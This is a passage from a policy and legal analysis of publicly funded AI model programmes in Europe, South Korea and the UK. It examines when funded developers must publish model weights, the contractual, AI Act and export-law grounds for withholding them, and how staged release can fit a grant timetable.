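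The promise of reproducibility may be harder to keep, because it also requires open training data. Domyn plans to collect data from institutional partners, and Sharka expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. A ministry might willingly share its records to improve a European model but not want them published. In that case, Domyn could release the weights, but the model would not be fully open.

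By October the plan had grown to about 500 billion parameters, with release under an open-source licence in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. On 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on the Leonardo supercomputer. This shows that Domyn can train a model on a public supercomputer and release it, but a model less than a hundredth of the planned size is little evidence of how the company would handle a risky one.

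### South Korea's competition between developers

Outside Europe, the US National Science Foundation has funded fully open models through an award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has instead let companies bid against each other on openness.

South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model Project gives selected teams processors, data and help with hiring. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* (The Asia Business Daily) reported that the teams' plans for openness had helped them win. *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (The Korea Times, 2025) reported that the ministry praised those plans because they would let other companies use the models commercially.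 The plans are more permissive than the non-commercial licence in the EU's first contest.

In such a system a company can propose any policy, but it may lose the public processors if it offers hosted access while its rivals offer commercial reuse. This creates much the same pressure to promise open weights as a demand from the ministry would, except that each team writes its own promise and could include an exception for a dangerous model. The evaluators would decide whether such an exception lowers a team's score.

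Upstage met its commitment early by putting Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. It also published a technical report on the model's development. Digital Today described Solar Open as the project's first result. In December, SK Telecom (2025) unveiled A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, well above the size that the EU would require two months later. SK Telecom presented it partly as a "teacher", a large model that developers use to train smaller and more specialised ones.

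The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months, but it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, after the first evaluation in January 2026. Naver Cloud had used existing open-source components for processing video and audio. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that the ministry believed this broke the minimum requirement to train from scratch with newly initialised weights.

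That rule is about national self-reliance, but it also gives Korean teams one less reason to keep their models private, because no other developer's licence can stop them from publishing weights they trained entirely themselves.

Motif Technologies, a late entrant, was eliminated next, in the August round. That round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgment and 25 for users' opinions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Neither openness nor safety had its own category, though the experts may have considered both. The three remaining teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, will get 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported.

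Frequent eliminations probably discourage slow testing. A team that spends two months checking a model for dangerous abilities has two months less to raise its benchmark scores, which earn the most points under this scheme.

### Awards without a clear duty to publish

The British government's terms for computing time vary considerably between schemes. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced funding for computer access for open-source developers. The government's *Open-Source AI Builder Pack* reserves 160,000 hours of processor time for teams from a hackathon that are building open-source AI tools. Each project receives between 10,000 and 20,000 hours.

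Here the government picks projects that are already open source, so openness is a condition of entry. The largest award, a hundredth of what each main winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge received, is enough to adapt a model but hardly enough to train a leading one. Open code that runs on somebody else's model could also count as "tools", so the scheme may not produce any new weights.

The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, but no money. Assessors look at the research, its ambition, the need for the machine, and whether the applicants have thought about ethics and responsible innovation. Openness is not among the criteria. Successful applicants receive the terms of the award with a formal offer letter and accept them by logging in and using the computer.

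Businesses in this scheme must cover part of the project's cost. For work close to a finished product, the computing award can cover at most 45 per cent of a small company's costs and 35 per cent of a medium-sized company's. A company that pays more than half of the costs has a fair argument for keeping the model's weights private, which may be why the government does not make open weights a criterion.

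Germany's *Next Frontier AI* challenge, run by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has three stages over 24 months. Up to ten teams can receive €3 million each, up to six then receive €8 million, and up to three finalists receive €15.5 million. The challenge page contains no requirement to publish weights, code or papers. Two of the ten teams listed there are in "stealth mode" and have not published their names.

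The reason is that SPRIND wants the contest's finalists to raise private money and become "Europe's next defining technology companies". The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* mentions up to €1 billion in follow-on funding for the three winners. Investors may hesitate to put that much into a company that has to give away its main asset, although some companies have raised a lot of money while publishing weights.

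SPRIND quotes its payments "plus VAT", which suggests procurement and not a grant, so any duty to publish would be in the contract.

Both SPRIND and the EU want to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI. SPRIND hopes to do this by creating companies with products to sell, while the EU is funding a model that European companies can use for free. The EU's planners must have accepted that American and Chinese companies can also use the weights once they are online.

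### The terms compared

A dash in the table means that the call document or announcement sets no rule on that point.

| Programme | What the developer must release | Licence | Deadline | Safety condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Europe call, 2024 | Weights, algorithms and anonymised training data | "Open", but for European actors through a European licensor | During a project of 24 to 36 months | Safety validation as a performance indicator, without a pass mark | Reduced grant |
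| Large AI Grand Challenge | The model or the research findings | Open source for non-commercial use | After 12 months | Civil applications only | — |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Weights and architecture | — | — | Compliance with the AI Act | — |
| South Korea's programme | Whatever the team proposed | Commercial use allowed, under the winning teams' proposals | — | — | No specific penalty, but the ministry can eliminate a team at each evaluation |
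| UK Open-Source AI Builder Pack | Open-source tools | — | — | — | — |
| UK AI open access call | — | — | — | Assessors consider responsible innovation | — |
| SPRIND Next Frontier AI | — | — | — | — | — |

None of these texts makes publication depend on what the developer finds when testing the finished model. The EU's 2024 call comes closest because it asks for a safety result.

### Promising to publish a model that does not exist yet

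Applicants to the Digital Europe call had to submit by 29 May 2024. The Commission planned to sign the grant agreement in February 2025, for a project of two to three years. A consortium could therefore promise in May 2024 to share a model that it might not finish until February 2028, without knowing which other models it would be competing with by then.

The checks before signature do not solve this. Under the call, an ethics review considers matters such as human oversight and fairness, and technical experts assess robustness, which the Commission defines as a system's "reliability not to cause unintentional harm". That definition leaves out deliberate misuse, the main worry with open weights. The reviewers also have only a plan of at most 70 pages to judge, so they can check whether the applicants intend to test for dangerous abilities, but not whether the model will have them.

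The Frontier AI Grand Challenge has a shorter timetable, with applications due in April 2026 and the model in 2027. The organisers asked for a model that outperforms the state of the art, so the promise to publish the weights is riskiest if EUROPA succeeds. It would then be committed to releasing one of the most capable models in the world, along with any dangerous abilities the model has. If EUROPA falls short, publishing the weights will probably add little to what people can already download.

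One reason not to exaggerate the problem is that developers know something about a model's abilities before it is finished. They choose the training data, can test smaller versions first, and can track the model's abilities during training. A group that scales up an existing model, as the 2024 call required, can also learn from the earlier version. All this helps developers predict general performance more than particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, which are harder to predict from a model's size and may depend on training the group has not yet planned.

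The other is that publicly funded language models have tended to trail the leaders. Money Today (2026) reported that, on the day of the second Korean evaluation, the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were significantly behind the global frontier. To show how good Solar Open was, Upstage compared it with a version of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were already public. If the two are about equally capable, releasing Solar Open probably added little risk.

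So the early promises have probably been harmless so far, at least for general language models, because the models turned out to have limited capabilities. The calls themselves contain no safeguards, and it would be unwise to count on limited capabilities in a contest that requires at least 400 billion parameters and has the stated aim of beating the best systems.

Under the Digital Europe call, a developer that finds a serious problem can ask for an extension, which requires a justified request and an amendment to the grant agreement. If the Commission agrees, the developer gets more time for tests, but the weights remain a deliverable. It can also license the model to vetted European users instead of releasing it openly. Winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge had the simplest option, which was to write a paper instead of releasing their model.

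EUROPA's announced terms include no such alternative, but the funder is also in a weaker position. The Commission can recover grant money but not computing time the developer has already used, and the developer is likely to have used most of its allocation before a finished model appears. The organisers could still demand compensation if the contest rules allow it, or reject the company if it applies again.

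For Domyn, the public promises may matter more than any penalty. The Commission has presented Domyn's model as proof that Europe can match the best through openness, and the company is asking governments for data on the understanding that the model will be open. If tests in 2027 showed that the weights were too dangerous to publish, Domyn would have to explain to the Commission and those governments why it was not releasing the weights.

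## Grounds on which a funded developer may or must withhold weights

A developer that has to explain why it is keeping its weights private, as Domyn might in 2027, needs to cite a rule. Some rules permit withholding, in which case the developer decides alone and records its reasons. Others require it, so publishing would break the contract or the law. A developer that has already promised to release its weights can keep them private only if the funder agrees to a change.

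EU grant terms cover all three situations. They clearly protect withholding weights for commercial reasons, but are much less clear about a model that turns out to be dangerous.

| Ground | Effect on the developer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property, including trade secrets | Permission | The owners of the weights |
| Legitimate interests | Permission | The developer, though the funder may dispute it |
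| Other constraints on open data | Permission or duty, depending on the constraint | The developer, in the data management plan |
| A partner's objection | Duty to hold back until the partner's interests are safe | The partner, if it can show significant harm |
| Security recommendation | Duty | The funder, usually after national authorities have looked at the proposal |
| Ethics requirement | Duty | An ethics panel |
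| Licensing limits in restricted calls | Duty, unless the funder approves the licence | The funder |
| Weights promised in the project description | No right to withhold without an amendment | The funder |
| Law outside the grant | Duty | Regulators and courts |

### Permissions in the standard terms

Under Horizon Europe, the general duty to disseminate results has three exceptions: the protection of intellectual property, "security rules" and "legitimate interests". The European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL)* (2023) has the same three.

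Intellectual property is the easiest ground to use. It is doubtful whether copyright protects weights, since no human wrote them, so in practice a company protects them by keeping them secret. The European Commission's annotations accept secrecy as a form of protection and rule out disseminating results that need protection as a trade secret. A company that plans to sell access to its model can therefore withhold the weights almost automatically.

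A university with no plans to commercialise its model has a weaker claim. Beneficiaries must protect their results only where protection is "possible and justified", and the annotations give a lack of commercial potential as a reason not to protect them. A university that claimed a trade secret only after a bad safety test would be using a commercial exception for a safety purpose. The funder might well accept the claim, but it is odd that a developer selling a harmless model can justify withholding the weights more easily than one that has a dangerous model and no plans to sell it.

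The exceptions for research data are broader. They matter if a project has listed its weights as a dataset or is one of the rare studies in which weights are data. The beneficiary may keep data closed if openness would harm its legitimate interests, "including regarding commercial exploitation", or conflict with "any other constraints". These constraints include privacy, confidentiality, security rules, the EU's competitive interests and the beneficiary's other duties under the grant. According to the annotations, beneficiaries "may or must" close data on these grounds. If a model can reproduce patients' records, the beneficiary must withhold the weights, because data protection law applies regardless of the grant's terms. Training data can also carry restrictions, such as the NIH's limits on models trained on genomic data.

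The model agreement does not require the funder to approve a project's reasons for withholding data before they go into the data management plan, and under the annotations, beneficiaries should update the plan when access arrangements change. A project can therefore close a dataset late in the grant by revising the plan, although a reviewer may later object. Where security rules apply, the project can also postpone depositing data, including sensitive weights, until after it ends.

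Project partners can also object to a release. Under the European Commission's model agreement, a beneficiary that wants to disseminate a result must give the other partners at least 15 days' notice and enough information to judge it. A partner can object within 15 days if it can show significant harm to its legitimate interests in the results or in its background. The annotations give two examples: disclosure of a partner's trade secret, and publication that makes it harder to protect the partner's own results. A software company would have a good case if its private code helped train the model and the model can reproduce that code. The beneficiary then has to wait until the consortium has dealt with the problem, for instance by removing material or delaying publication.

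A partner that objects only because it thinks the weights are too dangerous can't easily use this clause, because it must show harm to its own interests. It has a stronger position if it jointly owns the weights, since an open release would then probably need its consent anyway. Fifteen days is also very little time to test a model for misuse, but the partners can agree on a longer period.

### Security recommendations and ethics requirements

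Article 13 lets a party mark material as sensitive in writing. The other parties must then keep it confidential and may share it only with colleagues and project participants who need it and have a duty of confidentiality. This guards against a careless partner disclosing the weights, but the party that shared them can lift the restriction at any time.

Under Annex 5, beneficiaries may disclose information covered by a "security recommendation" to limit dissemination only after the funder has approved in writing. If the recommendation covers the weights, the developer must withhold them until the funder approves, even if it considers the risk low.

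These recommendations normally come before the grant begins. Applicants answer a security questionnaire, and the national security authorities of the participating countries may then examine the proposal and decide which parts need protection, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, a page by HaDEA, the EU agency for health and digital projects. The project records the outcome in the European Commission's form *Information on security issues (Security section)* (2022), which becomes a binding part of the grant agreement.

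The form has a table listing sensitive deliverables and the organisations allowed to see each one. Outsiders normally get no access, but the project can name in advance a group of recipients with an established need. For model weights, this would be a strict form of gated access, with the recipients listed in the contract. The table must not include information that is sensitive only for commercial reasons.

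Whether potential misuse belongs under the security questions or in the ethics review depends mostly on the kind of misuse. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) directs applicants to the security questions if their work could help criminals or terrorists, or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other misuse, such as discrimination, goes to the ethics review. One of the note's examples is a study of weaknesses in airport security, which could help airports or people planning to attack them. The note's remedies include publishing only part of a project's results. For an AI project, the obvious equivalent is to publish the paper and withhold the weights.

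The note's paragraph on AI calls only for "ethics by design", which means building ethical principles into a system during development. It does not cover what other people might do with a finished model. Applicants are also expected to foresee the danger when they write the proposal, and a group planning a general language model for small European languages could honestly report that it sees no security issue.

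Beneficiaries also have a procedure for dangers that appear later. The annotations require them to report "changes to the security situation" to the project coordinator, who must inform the funder immediately and, if necessary, ask for an amendment. The funder can also approve changes to the table of sensitive deliverables during the project. Neither document defines a change to the security situation. A slightly worrying benchmark score probably doesn't qualify, but a test showing that a model can plan attacks on power stations surely does, because the annotations list information on vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as a typical security issue.

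Projects with classified information also appoint a security advisory board of at least three people, who review deliverables throughout the project and propose ways to prevent misuse. An ordinary AI project will not have one, although the guidance note suggests that other projects consider appointing one. Such a board would be well suited to deciding whether to release weights, since its members would already know the project when a bad test result came in.

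Ethics panels can also add requirements, including after a check, review or audit during the project. Under Horizon 2020, the programme before Horizon Europe, ethics checks already covered risks that arose during a project, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research*. A panel could presumably require a project to keep its weights private, and the developer would then be obliged, rather than merely permitted, to withhold them.

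Possible military use is by itself a weak ground for withholding weights. Horizon Europe projects must focus on civil applications unless the call provides otherwise, but research whose results might also be useful to an army is acceptable under the annotations. Their example is an algorithm that could optimise military logistics.

### Whether danger to other people is a "legitimate interest"

Suppose that no panel has intervened and no security recommendation exists. The developer has tested its model, believes that criminals would misuse it, and wants to rely on its legitimate interests. Its argument has four premises:

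1. The agreement does not limit legitimate interests to commercial ones.
2. A beneficiary has an interest of its own in not equipping strangers to do serious harm.
3. That interest is legitimate.
4. Publishing these particular weights would damage it.

The first premise is sound because the agreement does not define the term, and the word "including" before "commercial exploitation" makes commerce only one example. The third is hard to dispute because the Commission's guidance note states that the risk of misuse "must be minimised". The fourth depends on the evidence, so a developer with careful test results has a much stronger case than one with only a general objection to open weights.

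A funder would attack the second premise, because the people in danger are outsiders and the exception exists to protect beneficiaries. The data clause refers to "the beneficiary's legitimate interests", and the annotations explain the exception to dissemination in the same way. When a beneficiary invokes its interests against a partner's plans to protect a result, it has to show how the plans would harm the beneficiary itself. The examples are about trade secrets and the protection of inventions. A separate exception covers security rules, and it would be largely unnecessary if every public danger already counted as a legitimate interest.

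That is a serious objection, but I think it proves less than it seems to.

Harm to outsiders usually also harms the beneficiary, through lawsuits, lost trust and staff who refuse to work on the next model. The dissemination clause refers to "legitimate interests" without specifying whose, and the clause on protecting results mentions those of the other beneficiaries "and any other legitimate interests", so the drafters evidently did not reserve the phrase for beneficiaries. Overlap with the security exception is no great problem, since commercial exploitation already overlaps with intellectual property.

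A funder has little reason to worry here that developers will invent dangers to escape their duties, because a developer that wants to withhold weights for commercial reasons can cite those reasons instead.

The developer can also argue from its ethical duties, without relying on the word "interests". Beneficiaries must meet the highest ethical standards, and the annotations list "minimising harm and maximising benefit" among the main principles for research. Under Annex 5, beneficiaries are also accountable for the wider impacts of their work. They may not disseminate results if doing so conflicts with their other obligations under the grant, so the developer must withhold the weights if publishing them would clearly violate these ethical duties.

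This argument has its own weakness, because the same ethics rules call for openness "where possible", and maximising benefit may favour release. The developer would have to show that the likely harm outweighs what other researchers would gain. It would probably succeed on either argument if it had a specific, well-documented test result. If the funder still disagreed, the dispute would normally go to the EU General Court, which is a slow process.

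NASA's *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022), known as SPD-41a, requires projects funded by NASA's science division to share publications, data and software. It lists its exceptions more specifically than the EU does. Most are for material that other rules already restrict, such as classified, export-controlled, proprietary or personal information. Researchers can easily check ordinary cases against the list, but it may not cover a model with an unexpected dangerous ability if no other law restricts that model yet. This gap hardly matters for software that sorts pictures of galaxies. For a funder of general-purpose models, the EU's vaguer wording has the advantage of covering dangers that nobody thought to list.

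### Calls restricted on strategic or security grounds

Some EU calls limit who may take part or control the participants, to protect Europe's strategic interests or security. Under such a call, beneficiaries need the funder's approval before they license results to anyone based in, or controlled from, an ineligible country. An open licence offers the weights to everyone, including companies in such countries.

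The wording of the standard clause suggests that the limits in the 2024 Digital Europe call apply to ordinary open licences, even though they seemed aimed at exclusive deals and changes of ownership. The clause refers to licences in general, and the annotations for Horizon Europe specify that it covers "exclusive or non-exclusive" ones. Horizon Europe also has a weaker rule for other calls, under which the funder may object to some transfers and exclusive licences but not to non-exclusive licences, so the drafters knew how to leave open licences out.

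The approval procedure does not suit an open release. The request has to describe the licensee in detail, explain the planned use and assess the effect on the EU's interests, and a developer cannot do that for everyone who might download the weights.

Horizon Europe's publishing rules provide a good argument against such a strict reading. Beneficiaries must publish their papers under CC BY, which is also a licence to the whole world. If every open licence needed approval, a project under a restricted call would have to ask before publishing an article, which is very unlikely to be the intention. But weights are more like data than like an article, since a competitor can use them directly. The annotations advise projects with strategic aims to keep data closed if openness would endanger those aims.

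A worldwide open licence is therefore compatible with the clause only if the funder agrees to it. A call that plainly asks for worldwide release might count as the funder's consent. The Digital Europe agreement also has an optional clause that requires public access to results under open-source licences, to ensure continuity or interoperability. If a restricted call activated this option, the specific duty to publish would presumably prevail, but a sensible consortium would get written confirmation.

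Otherwise the developer can either ask for approval or grant licences only to eligible users. The 2024 call took the second approach, limiting the licence to European actors. That restriction makes sense as a way to avoid licensing to parties in non-eligible countries, although it looked strange beside the words "open licence".

The clause is quite helpful to a developer with doubts about its model. The funder decides whether the finished weights can be uploaded, and the developer can include its test results in the assessment. But the funder would mainly consider Europe's strategic position, so it might approve the release of a risky model that gives no rival an advantage.

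### The AI Act

A grant agreement cannot oblige anyone to break the law, and Article 11 of the model agreement requires beneficiaries to comply with EU, international and national law. The AI Act is the most relevant EU law for large models. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a breach could cost a university far more than a grant reduction would.

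The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a group that publishes weights for any use can hardly rely on this exemption. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. In a consortium, the coordinator usually counts as the provider.

A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify under the guidelines. A project that chooses hosted or gated access for safety reasons may therefore have more paperwork than one that releases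 everything, which gives it a small incentive to release the weights openly despite the safety concerns.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

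Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Prelude 9B, the OpenEuroLLM model, has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (9.1 × 10^9) × 10^13, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is above the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models but only about an eighteenth of the compute at which the law presumes systemic risk. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the systemic-risk threshold.

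The second figure is for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. If 40 billion of the 500 billion parameters were active, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. A model trained on that many tokens crosses the threshold at about 167 billion active parameters. The advertised size of a planned model like EUROPA's is therefore not enough to determine which rules apply.

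Providers also have to count other training compute toward the threshold, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk.

A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and mitigate its risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not forbid open weights, even for these models. But a provider whose tests reveal a serious danger must mitigate it, and users can remove most safeguards once the weights are published. If no other mitigation works, the provider may have to withhold the weights. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall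 a model, though a recall would achieve little once thousands of people had copies.

A funded developer can calculate before training starts whether its model will cross the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. A consortium with a large training budget therefore knows early that it will have legal duties that may conflict with a promise to publish.

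The Act gives smaller projects little basis for withholding weights. Prelude's developers could not cite the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designated the model. A specialised model that designs molecules and generates no language would probably not count as general-purpose, however dangerous it was. For most publicly funded models, any right to withhold has to come from the grant terms or another law.

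### Export controls and published technology

Export law could be a ground for withholding weights. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Putting a file online for people outside the EU can count as an export. The list includes advanced chips and technology for producing certain pathogens, but it has had no entry for language-model weights as such.

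Even for listed items, the regulation generally exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. A developer might therefore need a licence to send controlled weights to one laboratory outside the EU, but not to let anyone download them. This gives developers who want to avoid export licensing a reason to release weights openly.

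The law is less clear on whether first publication needs a licence, since the material is not yet public at that moment. In 2012 the Dutch government took the view that it can, and required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread between mammals. A Dutch court agreed in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, which left the question open. Because the case concerned listed technology about a pathogen, it is a useful precedent for a model trained to produce that kind of knowledge but of little use for an ordinary chatbot.

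In January 2025, the United States issued an export rule covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, and four months later the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls have thus targeted selective transfers to foreign parties, and they rarely require a funded developer to withhold weights from the general public.

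### A failed misuse test in month 30

Suppose that in month 30 of a 36-month project, testers find that the project's model, after a little cheap fine-tuning, gives much better help with attacks on hospital networks than anything already available. The model has 9 billion parameters, so the AI Act's systemic-risk rules do not apply.

Under Horizon Europe's standard terms, the consortium can withhold the weights unless it promised in the project description to release them. Because it has no duty to publish them, it does not need to prove that its legitimate interests justify withholding them. It can leave details that would help an attacker out of its papers. It can also release the overall test scores openly while withholding the working attack instructions, and explain this in the next version of its data management plan.

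The coordinator should also report the result to the funder, because it looks like a change to the security situation. But if the funder responds with a security recommendation, the consortium can no longer decide for itself whether to release the weights. It may still need written approval two years later, even if other open models can do the same things by then and the danger has mostly passed.

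Suppose the project was funded under a call that specifies open weights, with release due in month 36. The exceptions for intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests limit the duty to disseminate, but the promise to deliver the weights is in Annex 1. Article 11 requires the consortium to carry out the project as described in that annex and to follow the call conditions, and it contains no exception for legitimate interests. The consortium could argue that the exceptions should apply by analogy, but the funder could answer that open weights were the reason for the grant.

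The developer should first tell the funder, since Article 19 requires beneficiaries to report immediately anything that affects their compliance with the agreement. It should then request an amendment, for example to replace public download with hosted access or with release to vetted users. Under the Digital Europe agreement, a request counts as rejected if the funder does not answer by the deadline, so the developer would still have to publish within the six remaining months.

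The funder can accept an amendment only if the change does not call the award into question or treat the applicants unequally. A rival that lost points for offering only hosted access would have reason to complain if the consortium were later allowed to do the same. A narrow request has the best chance of approval. The consortium could keep every other deliverable, serve the same users through its own servers, and tie the restriction to the failed test, so that the restriction ends if a later version passes.

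At the same time, the consortium should ask the funder to put the weights on the list of sensitive deliverables. If the funder agrees, the contract forbids release without written approval, and the funder could hardly reduce the grant because the consortium obeyed. This would be the strongest protection available, but only the funder can grant it. If the funder refuses both requests, or does not reply in time, the original promise will still be in force at month 36. The consortium must then either publish weights that it believes will help people attack hospitals, or miss the deliverable and accept the loss of money.

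## Fitting staged release into a grant timetable

The consortium in that example is stuck because its grant agreement sets a date for publishing the weights but includes no way to stop publication. A staged release plan could have included one. Staged release means giving more people more access to a model over time, and checking between steps whether to continue.

A simpler option is a plain delay, in which the developer keeps the weights until a fixed date and then publishes them whatever has happened. This can still reduce the risk, because other developers may publish equally capable models in the meantime. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so six months is probably long enough for others to overtake most publicly funded models. But outsiders learn nothing about the model while they wait.

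A developer can keep a model at hosted or gated access permanently. These levels of access become stages once the developer has decided what would make it move to the next one. A developer can also publish a smaller version of the model first, which limits what people get rather than who gets it.

### What each stage should find out

The developer runs the first tests before any outsider has access. It fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, as someone misusing it would, and compares the result with models anyone can already download. If the altered model gives clearly better help with something seriously harmful than those models do, the release should stop.

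Hosted access shows what a larger and less friendly group of people tries to do with the model. The results are easy to misread because the developer can block abuse as it appears. Published weights come without the filters on the developer's servers, so a hosted stage that went well only because of constant blocking is evidence against releasing the weights.

Gated access lets approved researchers fine-tune the model in ways the developer didn't think of and examine its internal workings. If they find that an alteration that requires few resources produces a dangerous ability, the developer should not proceed to full release. But if twenty groups have the weights when one of them reports such a result, the developer can ask the others to delete their copies but can't check that they have. The most demanding tests should therefore come before gated access, rather than between gated access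 and full release.

Smaller versions can show how fast an ability grows with model size. If a 7-billion-parameter version is much better at finding software flaws than a 1-billion-parameter version, the developer should test that skill carefully before releasing anything larger. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, since some abilities hardly show up in small models.

Whatever the stages, the developer should write down which results would stop the release before it starts. Otherwise, a team in its last funded month, with a press release ready, will be tempted to read an ambiguous result as a good one.

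### From GPT-2 to tiered release

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the largest because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Staging gave OpenAI nine months to watch how people used the smaller versions, but a model of the full size was available after about six, when two other researchers published one they had trained.

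More recent proposals would require stronger evidence than GPT-2's staged release, which could move to the next stage as long as there was no sign of harm. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers, in proportion to the safety they have demonstrated. They suggest using AISI's "safety case", a structured argument that combines precise claims about a system with the evidence for them.

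How a release plan treats silence matters for grants because project teams tend to stop communicating when their funding ends. If silence counts as permission, the model becomes public without a proper review, but if it counts as a stop, the model may stay restricted for years just because the postdoc who ran the tests has left.

Özcan and colleagues also point out that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A funded project that wants to stage its release has to write its own thresholds or get them from its funder.

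### How each form fits the grant terms

Horizon Europe's standard terms leave plenty of room for staged release, because a paper normally satisfies the duty to disseminate results "as soon as feasible". If a project has also committed to publishing the weights but named no date, it can reasonably argue that the same phrase allows it to test them first. The European Commission's annotations already have projects decide whether to protect a result before they disseminate it, so waiting for a safety decision as well would be a small extension. A delay with no tests and no decision date would be harder to defend.

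The ban on embargoes for papers does not directly affect the weights. The project must make a paper free to read on the day it appears, but it can keep the model behind an application form if the repository entry explains how to apply. It also chooses when to submit the paper. The exception is research in which the weights are data. OpenAIRE's *Unpacking insights*, advice from a European open-science organisation, gives the date of publication as the deadline for data linked to a paper. A team that studies a thousand small networks would therefore have to release them with the paper or justify keeping them closed.

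For data, the project sets most of the deadlines itself, in its data management plan. According to England and Tsoukala (2023), a project must produce or update the plan at month 6, in the middle of the project and at the end. The last update is a natural place to record a decision about full release.

The *Horizon Europe Data Management Plan* template is close to a form for gated access. It has questions about how long an embargo will last and why, how the project will check users' identities, whether it needs a committee to approve requests, and how access will work after the project ends. The reasons it gives for an embargo are time to publish and time to seek a patent, so a project that wants time for safety tests should explain that need in its own words.

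The duty to exploit results lasts for four years after the project ends, and giving some access to a model fits it better than giving none. The European Commission's model grant agreement defines exploitation to include further research outside the project and "creating and providing a service". Hosting a model provides a service, and an approved researcher who fine-tunes the weights is using them in further research, but storing the model unused is neither. If nobody is exploiting the results a year after the project ends, the beneficiaries must advertise them on the Horizon Results Platform, an EU website for finding interested users, unless the funder agrees otherwise in writing. Beneficiaries who advertise a model there can still vet everyone who responds.

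The table assumes that the project has published a paper about its model.

| Form | "As soon as feasible" | Duty to exploit for four years | Call that requires an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delay | Defensible with a reason and a date | Not met while nobody can use the model | Met if the delay ends before the deadline |
| Hosted access | Met | Met, as a service | Not met |
| Gated access | Met | Met, through approved users | Not met, unless the call itself limits who may have the weights |
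| Smaller model first | Met | Met for the smaller model | Met only if the smaller model satisfies the call |
| Staged release ending in open weights | Met | Met from the first outside access | Met if the last stage comes before the deadline |

Under an open licence, a staged release cannot end with hosted or gated access. The EU's 2024 call is a partial exception because its licence covered only European actors. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge required at least 400 billion parameters, so a smaller version would not have satisfied it, though the winner could publish one as a first step.

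A deeper conflict is that a staged plan is only worth having if a bad result can stop the release, while a call that requires open weights commits the project to releasing them whatever the result. The project can resolve this by promising, in its description of the work, to publish the weights if the model passes specified tests and to offer hosted access if it doesn't. Evaluators may mark such a proposal down, but it is much easier to include this condition before the grant is signed than to get an amendment in month 31.

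### A worked example over 36 months

Suppose a university and a small software company share a Horizon Europe grant of €3 million and jointly own the model they train. Training ends in month 30, and a paper appears in month 33. From then until the money runs out in month 36, the partners give the weights to approved researchers. They would like to publish the weights afterwards but have not promised to.

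| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 | The partners write the first data management plan, including the planned stages |
| 30 | Training ends and the partners start their own misuse tests |
| 33 | The paper appears, free to read, and gated access begins |
| 36 | The project ends, and with it nearly all reimbursement of costs |
| 38 | The final report is due, 60 days after the end |
| 41 | The funder makes the final payment, within 90 days of receiving the report |
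| 48 | The partners must advertise the model if nobody is exploiting it |
| 65 | The funder's right to start reviews and audits ends, two years after the final payment |
| 84 | The duty to exploit the results ends, and so does the clause on public emergencies |

The dates after month 36 assume that the partners submit the report on the last permitted day and that the funder pays on time.

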